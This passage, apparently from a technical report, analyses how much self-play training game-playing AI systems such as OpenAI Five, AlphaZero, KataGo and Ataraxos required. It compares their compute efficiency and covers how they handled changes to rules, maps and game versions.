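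Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 44 million chess games. Over nine hours, that is about 1,360 games a second. If each of the 5,000 chips played one game at a time, a game lasted about 3.7 seconds, close to the earlier estimate of just over three. A four-hour human tournament game lasts about 3,900 times as long.

| System | Games at once | Speed relative to human play | Play per day |
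|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | About 182,000 | 0.5 | 250 years |
| AlphaStar, one agent | 16,000 | About 0.6 | 25 years |
| AlphaStar, whole league | 192,000 | About 0.6 | 300 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | About 5,000 | About 3,900 | 117 million games, or 53,000 years at four hours each |

Nothing happens on a chessboard between moves, so a program that chooses its moves quickly can skip almost all of the four hours a human game might take. In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, units keep moving and fighting whether or not a player acts, and the simulator has to compute all of it. OpenAI and DeepMind therefore reached their large totals only by running many copies of the game at once.

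### What happened when OpenAI used more data

Running more games at once shortens training only up to a point, because each update starts from the network the last one produced. OpenAI Five went through about 7 million updates in a row. Extra machines could only help by averaging each update over more play, which made the update better. A single game is a noisy guide to which actions were good, and the noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of independent samples. Eight times as much data therefore reduces the noise by a factor of about 2.8, and once the noise is small, reducing it further helps little.

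Berner and colleagues measured the benefit by training small versions of the program for about a week each. Increasing the batch, the amount of play behind each update, from 123,000 steps to 983,000 cut the number of updates needed to reach a fixed level of skill by a factor of about 2.5. The program reached that level in less time, but it needed about 3.2 times as much experience (8 ÷ 2.5) because each update used eight times as much play.

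If the same ratio held throughout training, a run that took two months with the large batch would take five with the small one but need less than a third of the play. Berner and colleagues suspected that the small-batch run would take even longer, because the benefit of a large batch seemed to grow as the program improved. In that case, the small batch would also save less play. The tests don't show whether this is true, because they stopped at a skill rating of 175, below the 254 reached by the version that beat OG. The team also didn't adjust other settings, such as the size of each update, to suit each batch.

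The age of the data mattered more than OpenAI had expected. In another set of small runs, the team held data in a queue before the optimizers could use it. A delay of about eight versions of the network, only a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. An early design waited for whole matches to finish, so the data was sometimes hours old, and the updates based on it were often useless or harmful.

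Old data misleads because it records what happened when an earlier network played. Suppose an attack failed because the hero's teammates retreated. If the network has since learned to make them join in, the same attack might now succeed, but the old data would still count against it. AlphaStar partly corrected for this by giving less weight to actions that the current network had become less likely to choose:

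*w* = min(*p*_new / *p*_old, 1)

If the older network chose an action 40% of the time and the current one would choose it 10% of the time, the action gets a weight of 0.25. Vinyals and colleagues found that this correction made learning more stable. But it doesn't account for how the network's current teammates or opponents would have responded.

OpenAI found that using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Reaching a given skill therefore took more time and computation, but it didn't clearly take more new play. The team had increased reuse by removing machines that played the game while keeping the same optimizers, so the program that learned at half speed was also receiving only a half to a third as much new play. By the time it reached a given skill, it had used at least two-thirds as much new play as the normal program, and at most the same amount.

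Heavy reuse did much more damage. With an eighth of the game machines, the program used each sample about six times and seemed to stop improving at a rating below 75, while OpenAI's hand-coded bot was rated about 105. Repeated training on the same data may have fitted the network too closely to those games. But fewer machines also ran fewer games at once, which made the data less varied, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

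Producing more data than the optimizers could use helped slightly. The optimizers picked samples at random, so when the average sample was used once, some were used twice and others not at all. Doubling the number of game machines made repeats rarer, and that run eventually outperformed all the others in the test, although much of its play went unused. Berner and colleagues took these results as a sign of "how sample inefficient" their methods were.

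### Why the totals overstate the experience needed

OpenAI wanted to build the strongest program it could before a fixed date. Running another copy of the game was often cheaper than adding optimizers, and the network learned more per update from new data than from old, so it made sense to use more play whenever this saved time. DeepMind made a similar choice with AlphaZero, whose longer Go run trained on at most a tenth of the positions it produced. The totals therefore show how much experience these teams used, which can be far more than they needed.

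In 2019 OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of OpenAI Five's code and the lessons of the first run. Judging by the published settings, Rerun played about 170 years a day for roughly two months, or some 9,000 years in total. With a fifth of OpenAI Five's experience, it won more than 98% of its games against the final version of that program. Much of OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play evidently went into trying out designs and adapting to changes.

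Rerun's total practice was equivalent to about 4,000 to 6,600 professional careers, down from 20,000 to 33,000. A smaller batch might have reduced it further, to roughly 1,200 to 2,100 careers if its early 3.2-fold saving had held to the end. No one has tried to find the minimum for a program of that strength, so the true figure could be lower still. But the program originally needed more than 20,000 times as much practice as a person, and these adjustments reduce that ratio by a factor of perhaps 5 to 15.

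### Simulators that run on graphics chips

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar ran their games on ordinary processors and their networks on specialised chips, so data had to travel between the two at every step. A newer approach runs the game on the same chip as the network. *Pgx* (Koyamada, Okano and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of more than 20 games built this way, including chess, shogi and Go.

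Pgx stores many games, typically 1,024 on one chip, as a single block of numbers. One instruction then advances every board by a move. This suits a graphics chip, which is fastest when it does the same operation on many pieces of data. Data can also pass between the game and the network without leaving the chip.

Even the slowest game in the collection ran at about 100,000 moves a second on one NVIDIA A100, a graphics chip for data centres. Eight chips were on average 7.4 times as fast as one. Koyamada and colleagues also compared four of the games with two established Python libraries, PettingZoo and OpenSpiel, on a workstation with 256 processor cores. Pgx was at least ten times as fast with one graphics chip and about a hundred times as fast with eight.

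These speeds come from games between players that moved at random, with no network and no learning, so they don't show how quickly a program would improve. AlphaZero's 5,000 chips together made about 125,000 chess moves a second, and a single A100 could come close to that if it only had to apply the rules. But AlphaZero also ran 800 simulations for each move, or about 100 million a second. At 100,000 moves a second each, it would take about a thousand A100s to compute those positions, not counting the network's evaluations.

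Learning therefore still takes a lot of computation even when the simulator is fast. Koyamada and colleagues demonstrated training on small games, such as Go on a 9×9 board and chess on a 5×5 board, because the full-sized games would have been too expensive for many researchers. They also used a variant of AlphaZero that works with fewer simulations per move. For OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, even a free simulator would have cut the training cost by only about 30%.

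### Games and tasks that are hard to speed up

Moving a game onto graphics chips means rewriting its rules as operations on fixed-size blocks of numbers. This is manageable for chess, where the board always has 64 squares. Dota 2 is harder because it has many abilities that interact in special ways, and units that appear and disappear. Different copies of the game would often need different calculations at the same moment, which graphics chips handle poorly. In 2018 OpenAI noted that the game also received an update about every two weeks, so a rewritten version would need frequent changes to match.

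The computing power needed to simulate a game depends heavily on how much is happening in it. OpenAI's earlier one-against-one program played about 300 years of games a day on 60,000 ordinary processor cores, while the first five-hero system played 180 years a day on 128,000. The simpler game produced about three and a half times as much play per core.

Learning from images also takes more computation, because the simulator has to draw every scene. OpenAI estimated that for Dota 2, the drawing alone would have required thousands of graphics chips. It used game data instead, which is possible only when a simulator already keeps a list of every object and its position.

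Long tasks are difficult even with parallel simulation, because no single game finishes sooner. A developer can run a thousand two-hour games at once, but by the time the results arrive, the network that began the games is out of date. OpenAI could train on 34-second pieces of a match because OpenAI Five received rewards throughout the match and its value function estimated the rewards that would follow each piece.

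Physical tasks gain the least, because robots can't practice much faster than real time and every copy is a separate machine. At normal speed, 250 years of practice a day would take about 91,000 robots running day and night.

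## Leela Zero, KataGo and the falling cost of superhuman play

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five trained on thousands of chips, so almost no one outside a few large companies could attempt similar runs. But in 2019 a single programmer with fewer than 30 graphics chips (GPUs) trained a Go program stronger than one Facebook had trained on 2,000. Most of the reduction in computation came from using less for each game, while the number of games fell much less.

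### Volunteers and Facebook rebuild AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind published its method for AlphaGo Zero, but not the code or the trained network. The first AlphaGo had been hard to copy, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), because it learned from hundreds of thousands of games by strong players, and few people could get that much data. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, so outsiders lacked only the computing power.

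The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes how volunteers supplied its computing power by donating time on their own GPUs. The software came without a trained network, and *Learning to Play* (2026) calls training one a community effort. The training took years, and a chess version followed.

Facebook used its own machines to train the program that Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe in *ELF OpenGo*. The program followed AlphaZero's method closely but ran 1,600 simulations before each training move, as AlphaGo Zero had. Over 16 days, 2,000 GPUs played about 20 million games while eight more trained the network. Tian and colleagues judged the program superhuman after nine days, when it would have played about 11 million games at a steady pace. If a Go professional plays 10,000 to 60,000 games in a career, that is 190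 to 1,100 careers.

The evidence that it was superhuman comes mainly from an earlier prototype, trained in April 2018. It played five games against each of four professionals, ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, and won all 20. The prototype had 50 seconds a move on a single GPU, while the professionals could think for as long as they liked. It also beat that month's Leela Zero network by 980 games to 18. Nobody can reproduce the prototype, because its developers changed the code while it was training. They then trained the final network from scratch, and it won 60% of its games against the prototype, according to Facebook AI (2019).

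### How KataGo's author measured the saving

David Wu developed KataGo while at the trading firm Jane Street. Wu (2020) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that its main training run lasted 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. KataGo began with random moves and used no human games. In three 400-game matches under different time settings, it beat the final ELF OpenGo network in 60% to 64% of games.

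Wu's claim that KataGo used 50 times less computation than ELF OpenGo can be checked by comparing GPU time, because both programs used the same model of GPU. Facebook chose its final network from slightly before the end of the run, so Wu counted 13 to 14 days on 2,000 GPUs, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo averaged about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is 53 times less.

Leela Zero's volunteers had many kinds of hardware, so Wu also needed a measure that didn't depend on the chip. He assumed that the cost of evaluating one position grows with

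*b* × *c*²

where *b* is the number of blocks of layers in the network and *c* is the number of features, called channels, that each layer computes for every point on the board. KataGo started with 6 blocks and 96 channels, which gives 55,296. It finished with 20 blocks and 256 channels, which gives 1,310,720, or about 24 times as much. Multiplying by the number of evaluations gives the total cost of self-play. Wu had KataGo's exact count and estimated the other two from the length of their games and the number of simulations per move.

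He then rated many versions of the three programs using the results of about 21,000 games and compared how much computation each had needed to reach the same rating. KataGo was again about 50 times as efficient as ELF OpenGo, and it was about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero.

The figure for Leela Zero is much less certain, as Wu acknowledges. Some of its training data was no longer online, so he filled gaps. Bugs had slowed the first 10% to 15% of its run, which makes KataGo look better, but most of the other problems make KataGo look worse. Leela Zero had learned partly from games by Facebook's networks, and Wu did not count the computation those networks used. Its final network had 40 blocks, twice as many as KataGo's, and both programs ran the same number of simulations in the rating games even though Leela Zero's took more calculation. Wu therefore calls the 10-fold figure conservative.

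The saving over ELF OpenGo has a different weakness, because it depends on how long Facebook kept training. Tian and colleagues thought that half as many training steps might have given similar strength. If so, ELF OpenGo could have needed about 43 GPU-years, and KataGo's saving would be about 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found the same problem in image recognition. They calculated that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. But AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy two-thirds of the way through training, and counting only that part would reduce the saving to 30-fold.

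Wu also puts AlphaZero's Go run at about 41 TPU-years, which doesn't match DeepMind's figures. DeepMind's 2018 paper gives 13 days on 5,000 TPUs, or 178 TPU-years. The 34 hours given in the 2017 preprint would be 19 TPU-years. Wu's number corresponds to three days on 5,000 TPUs, so he may have been thinking of AlphaGo Zero's first run. The mistake doesn't affect his 50-fold claim, which relies only on ELF OpenGo.

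With the corrected figure, KataGo's advantage over AlphaZero in training efficiency looks larger. DeepMind described its first-generation TPU as roughly as fast as a high-end GPU of the time at running a neural network, while Tian and colleagues got about half a TPU's speed from each of their GPUs. By these estimates, AlphaZero's 178 TPU-years would equal 180 to 360 GPU-years, or about 130 to 250 times KataGo's total. But the two programs never played each other, and AlphaZero may have been stronger by the end of its much longer run.

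### What made KataGo learn faster

KataGo's first improvement deals with a conflict in AlphaZero's method. The value estimate is trained on game results, and each game has only one, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy is trained on the searches, so it benefits from deep ones, which make games slow. AlphaZero compromised with 800 simulations per move. KataGo instead searched deeply on a random quarter of its moves and shallowly on the rest, and trained its policy only on the deep searches.

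At first, a deep search had 600 simulations and a shallow one 100, so the average was 225. Suppose a program has 120 million simulations to spend on games of 200 moves:

| | 600 simulations for every move | KataGo's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average simulations per move | 600 | 225 |
| Games | 1,000 | 2,667 |
| Positions with a deep search | 200,000 | 133,000 |

Value training gets 2.7 times as many game results, and policy training loses only a third of its examples. The two search depths later rose to 1,000 and 200 simulations.

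The second improvement concerns exploration. Wu noticed that even with AlphaZero's random noise, a good move could go undiscovered if the first simulation made it look bad, because the search then dropped it. KataGo therefore gives each move the search has tried a minimum number of simulations:

*n* = √(2 × *p* × *N*)

Here *p* is the move's probability after the noise and *N* is the number of simulations so far. A move with a 2% chance gets at least five simulations out of 600. Most such moves are bad, and a network trained on the raw counts would learn to play them occasionally. KataGo removes the extra simulations from the policy's training target unless the move's search results justified them.

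AlphaZero's network processes the board in small overlapping patches, so information takes many layers to cross from one side to the other. But the best move in one corner can depend on a fight in another. KataGo also added global pooling to its network. This calculates the average and maximum of some features over the whole board, then feeds them back to every point. It makes it easier for the network to learn habits that apply across the whole board, such as strong players' tendency to choose simple moves when they are winning.

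KataGo's largest gain came from giving its network more to predict. AlphaZero's network learns to predict who will win. KataGo's also had to predict the final score and which player would own each of the board's 361 points at the end of the game. Ownership decides the result, because the player with more points wins after the second player's bonus is added.

If a program judges nine areas of the board correctly and one wrongly, and loses because of that one, the result alone doesn't show which area it misjudged. Training therefore adjusts its judgement of all ten, and the errors average out only after many more games in which different areas go well and badly. The final ownership of each point shows the mistake after one game. OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and kills worked somewhat similarly, giving earlier and more specific feedback than the result. But OpenAI's developers had to guess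 how much gold was worth, whereas in Go the points add up exactly to the score.

Wu also had the network predict the opponent's next move, and gave it some Go knowledge as input. The input included which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, a sequence of captures that AlphaGo Zero had been slow to learn. Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo still misjudged ladders late in training.

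To measure each technique, Wu trained versions of KataGo without it for about two days. He then compared how much longer they took than the full program to reach the same strength:

| Technique | Saving in training time |
|---|---|
| Mixing deep and shallow searches | 1.37 times |
| Forced simulations and pruned policy targets | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
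| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| All six multiplied together | 9.1 times |

Multiplying the factors assumes that each technique helps just as much when combined with the others, which Wu did not test. He thought 9.1 was probably too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Even so, 9.1 is less than a fifth of the full 50-fold saving. Wu attributes some of the gap to differences in engineering, which he didn't have the resources to test at Facebook's scale. Starting with a small network must also have helped, since KataGo played its weakest games with networks that needed a fraction of the computation the final one did.

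Without the Go-specific inputs and shortcuts, the product is still 5.9. Predicting ownership also relies on how Go is scored, but the other techniques could in principle work in many games.

### Cheaper games and fewer games

ELF OpenGo had played about 17 million games by the time it produced its final network. KataGo passed it after 4.2 million, a quarter as many. The cost of a game fell much further, from about 136 seconds on one GPU to about 11:

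| | ELF OpenGo | KataGo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 17 million | 4.2 million | 4 times |
| GPU time per game | 136 seconds | 11 seconds | 13 times |
| Total | 74 GPU-years | 1.4 GPU-years | 53 times |

KataGo's games took little computation mainly because it averaged roughly 225 to 400 simulations a move, compared with 1,600 for ELF OpenGo, and used small networks early on. It also played some games on smaller boards. None of this reduced the number of games it needed, and mixing deep and shallow searches actually produces more games for the same computation. Global pooling and the additional predictions more likely explain why KataGo needed fewer games, because they let the network learn more from each one.

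AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. KataGo played only slightly fewer, which is still as many as a professional would play in 70 to 420 careers. It probably reached human level with fewer games than that, since Wu judged that even his two-day test runs had become about as strong as a professional. If KataGo had played at a steady rate over the 19 days, it would have played about 440,000 games in two days, or 7 to 44 careers' worth. The true number was probably higher, because the small early networks played faster.

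The KataGo networks that Go players use today trained on many more games, with far more computation, much of it from volunteers. They are considerably stronger than the version that could beat ELF OpenGo after 1.4 GPU-years of training.

Hernandez and Brown estimated that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go with an eighth of the computation. But AlphaZero needed at least twice as many games as AlphaGo Zero to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. An experiment by Tian and colleagues helps explain this. They trained small networks with each procedure for 12 hours, and the network trained with AlphaZero's procedure beat the other 100–0. AlphaGo Zero's procedure repeatedly stopped to test new networks and discard unfinished games. Without those interruptions, Facebook's machines produced more than five times as many games.

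(The factor of eight is itself uncertain. Hernandez and Brown don't specify which AlphaGo Zero run they used for the cost. DeepMind had compared AlphaZero with a short run, so using the cost of the 40-day run would exaggerate the saving.)

Hernandez and Brown also credited Rerun, OpenAI's second Dota 2 run, with a five-fold saving in computation. They warned that both game results came from single research groups over short periods. In image recognition, where they had seven years of data, the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every 16 months. The best network made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures than AlexNet and used half as much computation per pass. Most of that saving came from the fewer passes, whereas KataGo saved mainly by using less computation per game.

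All these figures count only the final training run, not the failed designs and test runs before it or the work of earlier teams. Wu could start from a method DeepMind had already shown to work. Hernandez and Brown thought that reaching a new ability for the first time probably involved larger reductions in computation than any they could measure. They guessed that the program that first learned Atari games, if simply enlarged, might have needed at least 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo to play Go equally well.

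### Chess on one machine

By 2026 one person could train a strong chess program in a weekend. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a randomly initialized network for 2.5 days on a single machine with eight GPUs. The network played 3.25 million games and ran about 100 billion simulations, compared with 44 million games and as many as 2.8 trillion simulations for AlphaZero.

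The finished program was not as strong as AlphaZero. Braun tested it against Stockfish 13, which was limited to examining 200,000 positions before each move. The Stockfish in DeepMind's first match could examine about 4 billion. Braun's program ran 100,000 simulations a move, which took an estimated five seconds or less, and won 25 games, drew 56 and lost 19.

Braun estimates the program's rating at 3,251, using a published calibration of Stockfish at different limits. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2,500, so the program would be superhuman if its scale roughly matches the human one, but no human played it. Its rating also depends heavily on search, and was about 2,900 with 1,000 simulations a move and about 1,700 with none. If a grandmaster plays 10,000 to 100,000 games in a career, the program's practice equals 33 to 325 careers.

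Some of KataGo's techniques worked in chess. Braun's network starts small, uses a form of global pooling, and learns to predict the next position's search result and the number of moves left. But mixing deep and shallow searches did not help. In Braun's test, shallow searches used 43% of the simulations but did not directly train the policy. They helped in Go because games are long and results are scarce. Chess games are shorter and their results are often clearer, so the network was already learning to predict results well. The final version used the same number of simulations for every move, and increased that number from 300 to 800 during training.

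Braun also tried to predict which positions needed a deeper search. The resulting policy targets agreed more closely with those from very deep searches, yet the program learned less well and fell 60 to 100 rating points behind. This may be because the positions given shallow searches were easy. Their results would match those of deeper searches, but they would also mostly repeat the network's existing predictions, leaving it little to learn.

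The program trained on each new position about four times. In short tests, using each position up to eight times produced similar strength, whereas much less reuse had slowed OpenAI Five's training. This may be because the moves a search recommends in a chess position are still reasonable after the network changes, while a record of a Dota 2 fight soon goes out of date.

### Stratego for a few thousand dollars

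In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board. Stratego is a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. In Texas hold'em poker, an opponent can have only 1,326 hands.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego through self-play alone. In 2025 it played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom one veteran competitor called the best Stratego player ever. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had time to prepare between games, knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and earned money for each win or draw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the world championship.

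The main training run took a week on 16 H100s, a recent NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Training a second network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, took four days on four more. The two runs used a total of 0.35 GPU-years and cost a few thousand dollars, according to Sokota and colleagues. An H100 is much faster than the GPUs that trained KataGo, so the two programs' GPU-years aren't directly comparable.

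Hidden information makes self-play prone to the rock-paper-scissors cycles that led DeepMind to build a league for AlphaStar. A Stratego player who always bluffs in the same way becomes easy to beat, but changing strategy abruptly can start a new cycle. Ataraxos learned Stratego without a league. Its training penalized it for moving too far from random play, and its developers gradually weakened the penalty while making the updates to its network smaller. When they weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became predictable and stopped learning. Ataraxos needed no human games, unlike AlphaStar, whose penalty pulled it towards human strategies.

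Ataraxos also learned only from moves that turned out much better or worse than it had predicted. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. It also reduced the amount of play the program needed, though Sokota and colleagues could not fully explain why.

They estimate that their main run took a thirtieth of the games and a five-hundredth of the computing cost of DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, which had not reached the level of the best humans. As with KataGo, the cost fell much further than the number of games. Part of the difference came from a simulator that ran on the GPUs and could process millions of moves a second.

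Ataraxos still played 163 million games, nearly 40 times as many as KataGo. At half an hour each, they would take a person about 9,300 years of nonstop play. Even if Niemeijer had played 100,000 games of Stratego in his life, Ataraxos would have played 1,600 times as many.

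## What happens when rules, maps or versions change

Chess and Go have had stable rules for centuries, so a program can play millions of games under the same rules. Dota 2 and StarCraft II change every few weeks or months, as their publishers release new maps and items and adjust the strength of units. After an update, a neural network might have to start learning again from scratch, which a human professional doesn't have to do.

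OpenAI altered its trained network to fit each change in the game, then continued training. DeepMind kept AlphaStar on maps it had trained on, and trained AlphaZero from scratch for each new set of chess rules. KataGo trained on varied rules from the start, which avoided the problem.

### Surgery on OpenAI Five

During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions, and OpenAI's engineers kept adding game features, enlarging the network and giving it more information. Many of these changes altered the network's shape, so the engineers could not just load the old weights into the new network. Berner and colleagues developed methods, which they called surgery, for altering the trained network so that it kept its skill and could continue training.

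In October 2018, for example, they added timers showing when neutral monsters and certain bonuses would appear. Suppose one unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results (the numbers are invented):

| Input | Value | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero's health | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance to the enemy | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Time until monsters appear | 0.6 | – | 0 |
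| **Output** | | **0.8** | **0.8** |

The new weight is 0, so the output stays at 0.8 whatever the timer shows, and the program plays exactly as before. Training can still change the weight, because the size of the adjustment depends on the input's value, not the weight's. If a higher output would have led to better results, training might move the weight from 0 to 0.06, and the timer would begin to affect play.

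Adding units inside the network took more care. The engineers gave each new unit random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so it had no effect on the rest of the network at first. If they had set both to zero, training could not have changed either. This method did not work for the network's memory, whose units feed back into one another. When OpenAI doubled the memory in August 2018, increasing the network from 44 million adjustable numbers to 157 million, the engineers gave the new connections random weights small enough not to lower the program's rating noticeably.

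When Valve released a new version of the game, the engineers often just switched to it, and the old network played well enough to adapt. They phased in other changes by slowly raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%. They learned the value of this when they let the network control buyback (paying gold to revive a dead hero immediately), which a hand-written rule had handled until then. At first the network made worse buyback decisions than the rule. Because both teams were misusing buyback, the network began adapting the rest of its strategy to games full of bad decisions, and its overall skill fell.

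OpenAI performed over twenty surgeries in ten months, and many other attempts failed. One of the last changes was a switch to version 7.21d of Dota 2, eight days before the match against OG. There was no time to train a new network, so OpenAI Five needed to keep what it had already learned to play that match on the current version.

OpenAI Five also had a lot of time to practise on the new version. At its average of 250 years of play a day, it could have played up to 2,000 years in those eight days, while an OG player practising 12 hours a day would have played for fewer than 100 hours. Its old skill clearly carried over, but the match doesn't show that the program could adapt as quickly as a person.

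### Why Rerun ended up stronger

Surgery may also have held OpenAI Five back. After the OG match, OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch without surgery, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Training Rerun took 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 20% of what OpenAI Five had used.

(The published dates for Rerun disagree. The main text of the paper has it running from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is 25 days, but also says it took two months. An appendix gives the end date as 12 July, which makes 55 days, and the list of Rerun's settings includes a change on day 42. The June date is probably a slip.)

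Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five levelled off below the skill Rerun reached, but they don't establish why. OpenAI Five may have been held back by habits it formed in older versions of the game, with a smaller network and different information. Surgery preserved those habits, including any flaws. The engineers had also experimented with OpenAI Five's settings for months, whereas Rerun followed a simple schedule based on what had worked. OpenAI trained only one program each way, so the result can't separate these explanations. Rerun was still improving when training stopped, so its full advantage may have been larger.

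Surgery still saved time. OpenAI roughly estimated that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10. The saving was probably smaller, since the team would have made fewer changes if each one had meant starting again. But the team could not have begun with Rerun, because Rerun's design came out of the first run. Surgery made sense until the game and the program had settled, after which it made sense to start again.

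### AlphaStar's four maps

Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft II, changed the game's selection of maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's test on the public ladder. Four of the seven maps in the new selection had also been in the old one. Vinyals and colleagues chose not to retrain AlphaStar and tested it only on those four.

This was within the rules, because human players also have to select at least four maps and can avoid the rest. But AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating is no evidence of how well it would have played on unfamiliar maps. Its network received the height of the ground and the places where units could walk or build, so it could have run on the three new maps without being modified. DeepMind's published tests don't show whether it would have adapted to the new terrain or had learned habits that worked only on the maps it had practised on.

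AlphaStar learned from human replays of StarCraft II versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6, but played its ladder games on version 4.9.3. Vinyals and colleagues don't specify which version the league trained on. It may have trained on an older version, in which case AlphaStar's own skill carried over to a newer one, or it may have trained on 4.9.3, in which case only the human strategies came from older versions.

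### Training KataGo on many versions of Go

David Wu wanted KataGo to help amateurs analyse their games, and amateurs play Go on several sizes of board and under several sets of rules. He varied both throughout training:

| Feature | Training games |
|---|---|
| Board size | 19×19 in 37.5% of games at first and 50% after two days; otherwise 9×9 to 18×18, with larger boards more common |
| Komi, the points White receives for moving second | Usually between 4 and 10, but occasionally much higher or lower |
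| Ko rules, which ban repeating a position | Two versions, equally often |
| Suicide, a move that removes the player's own stones | Legal in half the games |
| Handicap | Up to three free moves for Black in 5% of games |

KataGo's network received the rules and the komi as inputs, along with the position, because the same final position can be a win or a loss depending on them. For example, if Black finishes 7 points ahead before komi, Black wins when the komi is 6.5 and loses when it is 7.5.

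Wu points out that most earlier reproductions of AlphaZero in Go could handle only one board size and set of rules, while a single KataGo network could handle all these variations. He thought the variety had little effect on its strength or speed of learning, though his experiments did not test this directly. Any harm can't have been very large, since KataGo beat ELF OpenGo under standard conditions with far less computation. Going by Wu's training records, only about 2 million of its 4.2 million games were on a full-sized board, so it may have learned something useful from the games on smaller boards.

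*AlphaViT* (2024) provides more direct evidence that experience carries over between board sizes. It describes game-playing programs whose networks accept boards of different sizes, and reports that networks trained on small boards were a useful starting point for larger ones. It also cites 2021 research in which networks transferred well between board sizes or minor variants of a game, but badly between games with substantially different rules. Sometimes the earlier training hurt a network's play even after further training on the new game.

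KataGo had trained under every type of rule Wu expected it to face, so its success doesn't show that it could adapt to an unexpected one. Wu could plan for the variations because Go players already knew them. OpenAI's engineers could not have trained for Valve's next update in the same way, because they didn't know what would be in it.

### AlphaZero on altered chess rules

An AlphaZero network trained on shogi or chess can't play Go well, as *Learning to Play* notes. DeepMind therefore started again even when it changed a single rule of chess. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained separate networks for ordinary chess and nine variants to find out which might make good games. Each network then played 1,000 games against itself at one minute a move, and 10,000 faster ones from which the researchers estimated how much each piece was worth:

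| Variant | Rule change | White's score | Value of a queen, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | – | 50.8% | 9.5 |
| No-castling | No castling at all | 51.3% | 9.5 |
| No-castling (10) | No castling for the first ten moves | 50.4% | 9.9 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 50.3% | 9.6 |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins the game | 51.1% | 9.0 |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 54.0% | 7.1 |
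| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from the third rank | 50.9% | 8.3 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can move backwards | 50.1% | 9.4 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can move sideways | 50.5% | 5.9 |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 50.8% | 9.4 |

The chess variants Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No-castling and Stalemate=win produced the fewest draws. Every variant had more draws when AlphaZero had more time to search, so some of them may simply be harder to play well.

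Each network trained on about 4.1 billion positions, in a million steps of 4,096 positions each. The program used an average of 0.12 training samples for every position it played, which implies that it played about 34 billion positions for each variant, ten times as many as in AlphaZero's original chess run. At 80 moves a game, that is as many games as 4,000 to 43,000 grandmasters play in their careers, to learn chess with one altered rule. This was probably far more than AlphaZero needed, because the researchers didn't look for a minimum.

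They also didn't try further training the network that already knew ordinary chess, but their measurements suggest how much of its experience might have been useful. In No-castling chess, the pieces are worth nearly the same as usual, though the rook is somewhat weaker. In Pawn-sideways chess, a queen is worth fewer than six pawns and a rook only three, so a network trained on ordinary chess would badly misjudge many exchanges.

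Tomašev and colleagues also compared the opening moves that each network preferred without search. They used the KL divergence, the same measure that penalised AlphaStar for abandoning human play. For No-castling chess, the divergence from ordinary chess was 13.19. If this covers 20 moves, counting each side's separately, as their other opening measurements do, the average per move works out as:

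e^(−13.19/20) ≈ 0.52

The ordinary chess network therefore gave the No-castling network's opening moves about half the probability that the No-castling network gave them. The same calculation gives 88% for Stalemate=win and 36% for Pawn one square. Knowledge of ordinary openings would be almost as useful in Stalemate=win as in ordinary chess, but much less useful in Pawn one square, where pawns can't advance two squares on their first move.

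The researchers also estimated how many extra moves a player of ordinary chess should consider in each variant. If a player trained on ordinary chess considers moves A and B equally, while an expert in the variant considers A and C equally, the first player needs to add one move, C. In Pawn one square, the number of extra moves was highest at the start and fell as the opening progressed. In Self-capture chess it slowly rose, probably because capturing one's own pieces becomes useful later in the game.

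These comparisons cover only the opening and leave out AlphaZero's search. If DeepMind had put the ordinary chess network into a simulator with the new rules, the search would have considered only legal moves from the first game onward. The search could have corrected some of the network's mistakes, but it would still have relied on the network's outdated evaluations of the positions it reached.

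### How people adapt

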